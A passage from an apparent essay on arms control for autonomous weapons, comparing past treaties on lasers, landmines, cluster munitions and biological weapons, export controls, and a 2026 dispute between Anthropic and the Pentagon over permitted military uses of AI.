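In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. They found that restraint lasts when states want it and can maintain it. States weigh how horrible a weapon seems against its military value, and military value usually counts for more. They can keep a rule more easily if it is simple, they can see whether others obey it, and only a few countries have to agree.

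The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995, and the ban has worked well without inspections. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently and allows those that dazzle them temporarily, so armies gave up little. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly allow terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself to a target that a person has chosen. Armies could then still attack most of the same targets.

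Landmines were a harder case because armies already relied on them. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and all five have since left. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. These countries feared being the only side without mines in a war with Russia, which is the outcome worth 0 in the table above. But the five that left had kept the treaty for years while Russia was free to use mines, and they withdrew openly, in the way the treaty allows.

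The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions has had some influence without the main military powers, but it has not ended the weapons' use. Neither Russia nor Ukraine joined the treaty, both have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Asaro argues that such bans still make weapons less profitable to produce and more politically damaging to use, even if they do not eliminate them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016 although the United States had not joined the treaty.

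Biological weapons may be the closest parallel to drone software, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The 1972 treaty banned the weapons but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiators later drafted rules for inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats. Most countries seem to have complied anyway. Germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield, so countries had little reason to break the ban. They would have more reason to break a ban on autonomous drones, which are useful in battle.

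Complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. In the early 20th century, states tried to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, but abandoned those limits in wartime. This is a bad sign for the part of the ICRC's two-tier approach that would limit where and for how long armies may use autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons that target people is simpler and has a better chance of lasting.

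Scharre and Lamberth cite the lawyer Rebecca Crootof's point that a ban is hardly successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. *Warfare* (2026) lists Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea among the states that were not early supporters of a ban.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it. States have broken binding treaties in war and kept informal agreements for decades. If that is right, how clear the rules are may matter more than whether the Geneva instrument is binding, a disputed question that the parties postponed in November 2026.

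Scharre and Lamberth say that rules about new technology should describe a weapon's purpose, not its technical details. In 1899, states banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released the gas from canisters instead. The CCW experts' definition does not depend on a weapon's purpose, which at least makes it harder for a government to evade the rules by describing a hunting drone as something else.

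### Measures short of a full ban

The political philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus defends a distinction based on the target. In *Much Ado About Killer Robots* (2013), he notes that many autonomous weapons are designed to attack objects with a fairly clear signature, such as the emissions of a radar station. A blanket ban would cover these as well as machines that try to tell fighters from civilians. Banning only weapons that target people would avoid this, though a drone that attacks trucks also kills the drivers. Inspectors would again have trouble with the software, because a captured drone that could recognise people might be designed to hunt them, to follow someone an operator had chosen, or to avoid them.

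Limiting where and for how long autonomous weapons can operate benefits an army even if its enemy ignores such limits, because the army's own weapons have fewer chances to attack the wrong people. The army also loses the chance to attack some targets. A government may abandon these limits in a desperate war, but it can start using them without a treaty.

Export controls could make autonomous weapons harder to build, but according to Hindustan Times, two existing agreements cover neither the autonomy software for small drones nor the chips that run it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, restricts exports of missiles and drones based on their payload and range. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Extending either agreement would be difficult because Russia belongs to both and both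 decide by consensus.

Some hardware would get past even strict controls. Nvidia says it does not sell its Jetson Orin computers in Russia, but resellers offer them. Civilian robots also use them, and students buy them. Controls might raise the price and reduce the supply, which matters for an army that wants hundreds of thousands of drones. They would do much less to limit the spread of software, which anyone can copy once it has leaked.

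### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also refuse to take part. Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, so the company was not calling for a permanent ban.

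The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those in law. It held that the government, not a private contractor, should decide how the armed forces operate. The principle is sound, but American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" would include them. Max Tegmark argued on 27 February that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should write such limits into law.

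The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

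The majority's concern is related to Klincewicz's. If a supplier can change a model after an army has built it into a weapon, someone outside the army can change what the weapon does. This applies to any company that keeps such access, whatever its views on autonomous weapons. An army could avoid the risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers.

Anthropic's refusal would not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because a small classifier on a cheap computer does not need one of the most advanced models. Refusals could matter more for software that plans attacks by many weapons at once. But an army can still turn to another company or to a model that anyone can download, and other suppliers have seen from the designation what may happen to them if they refuse.
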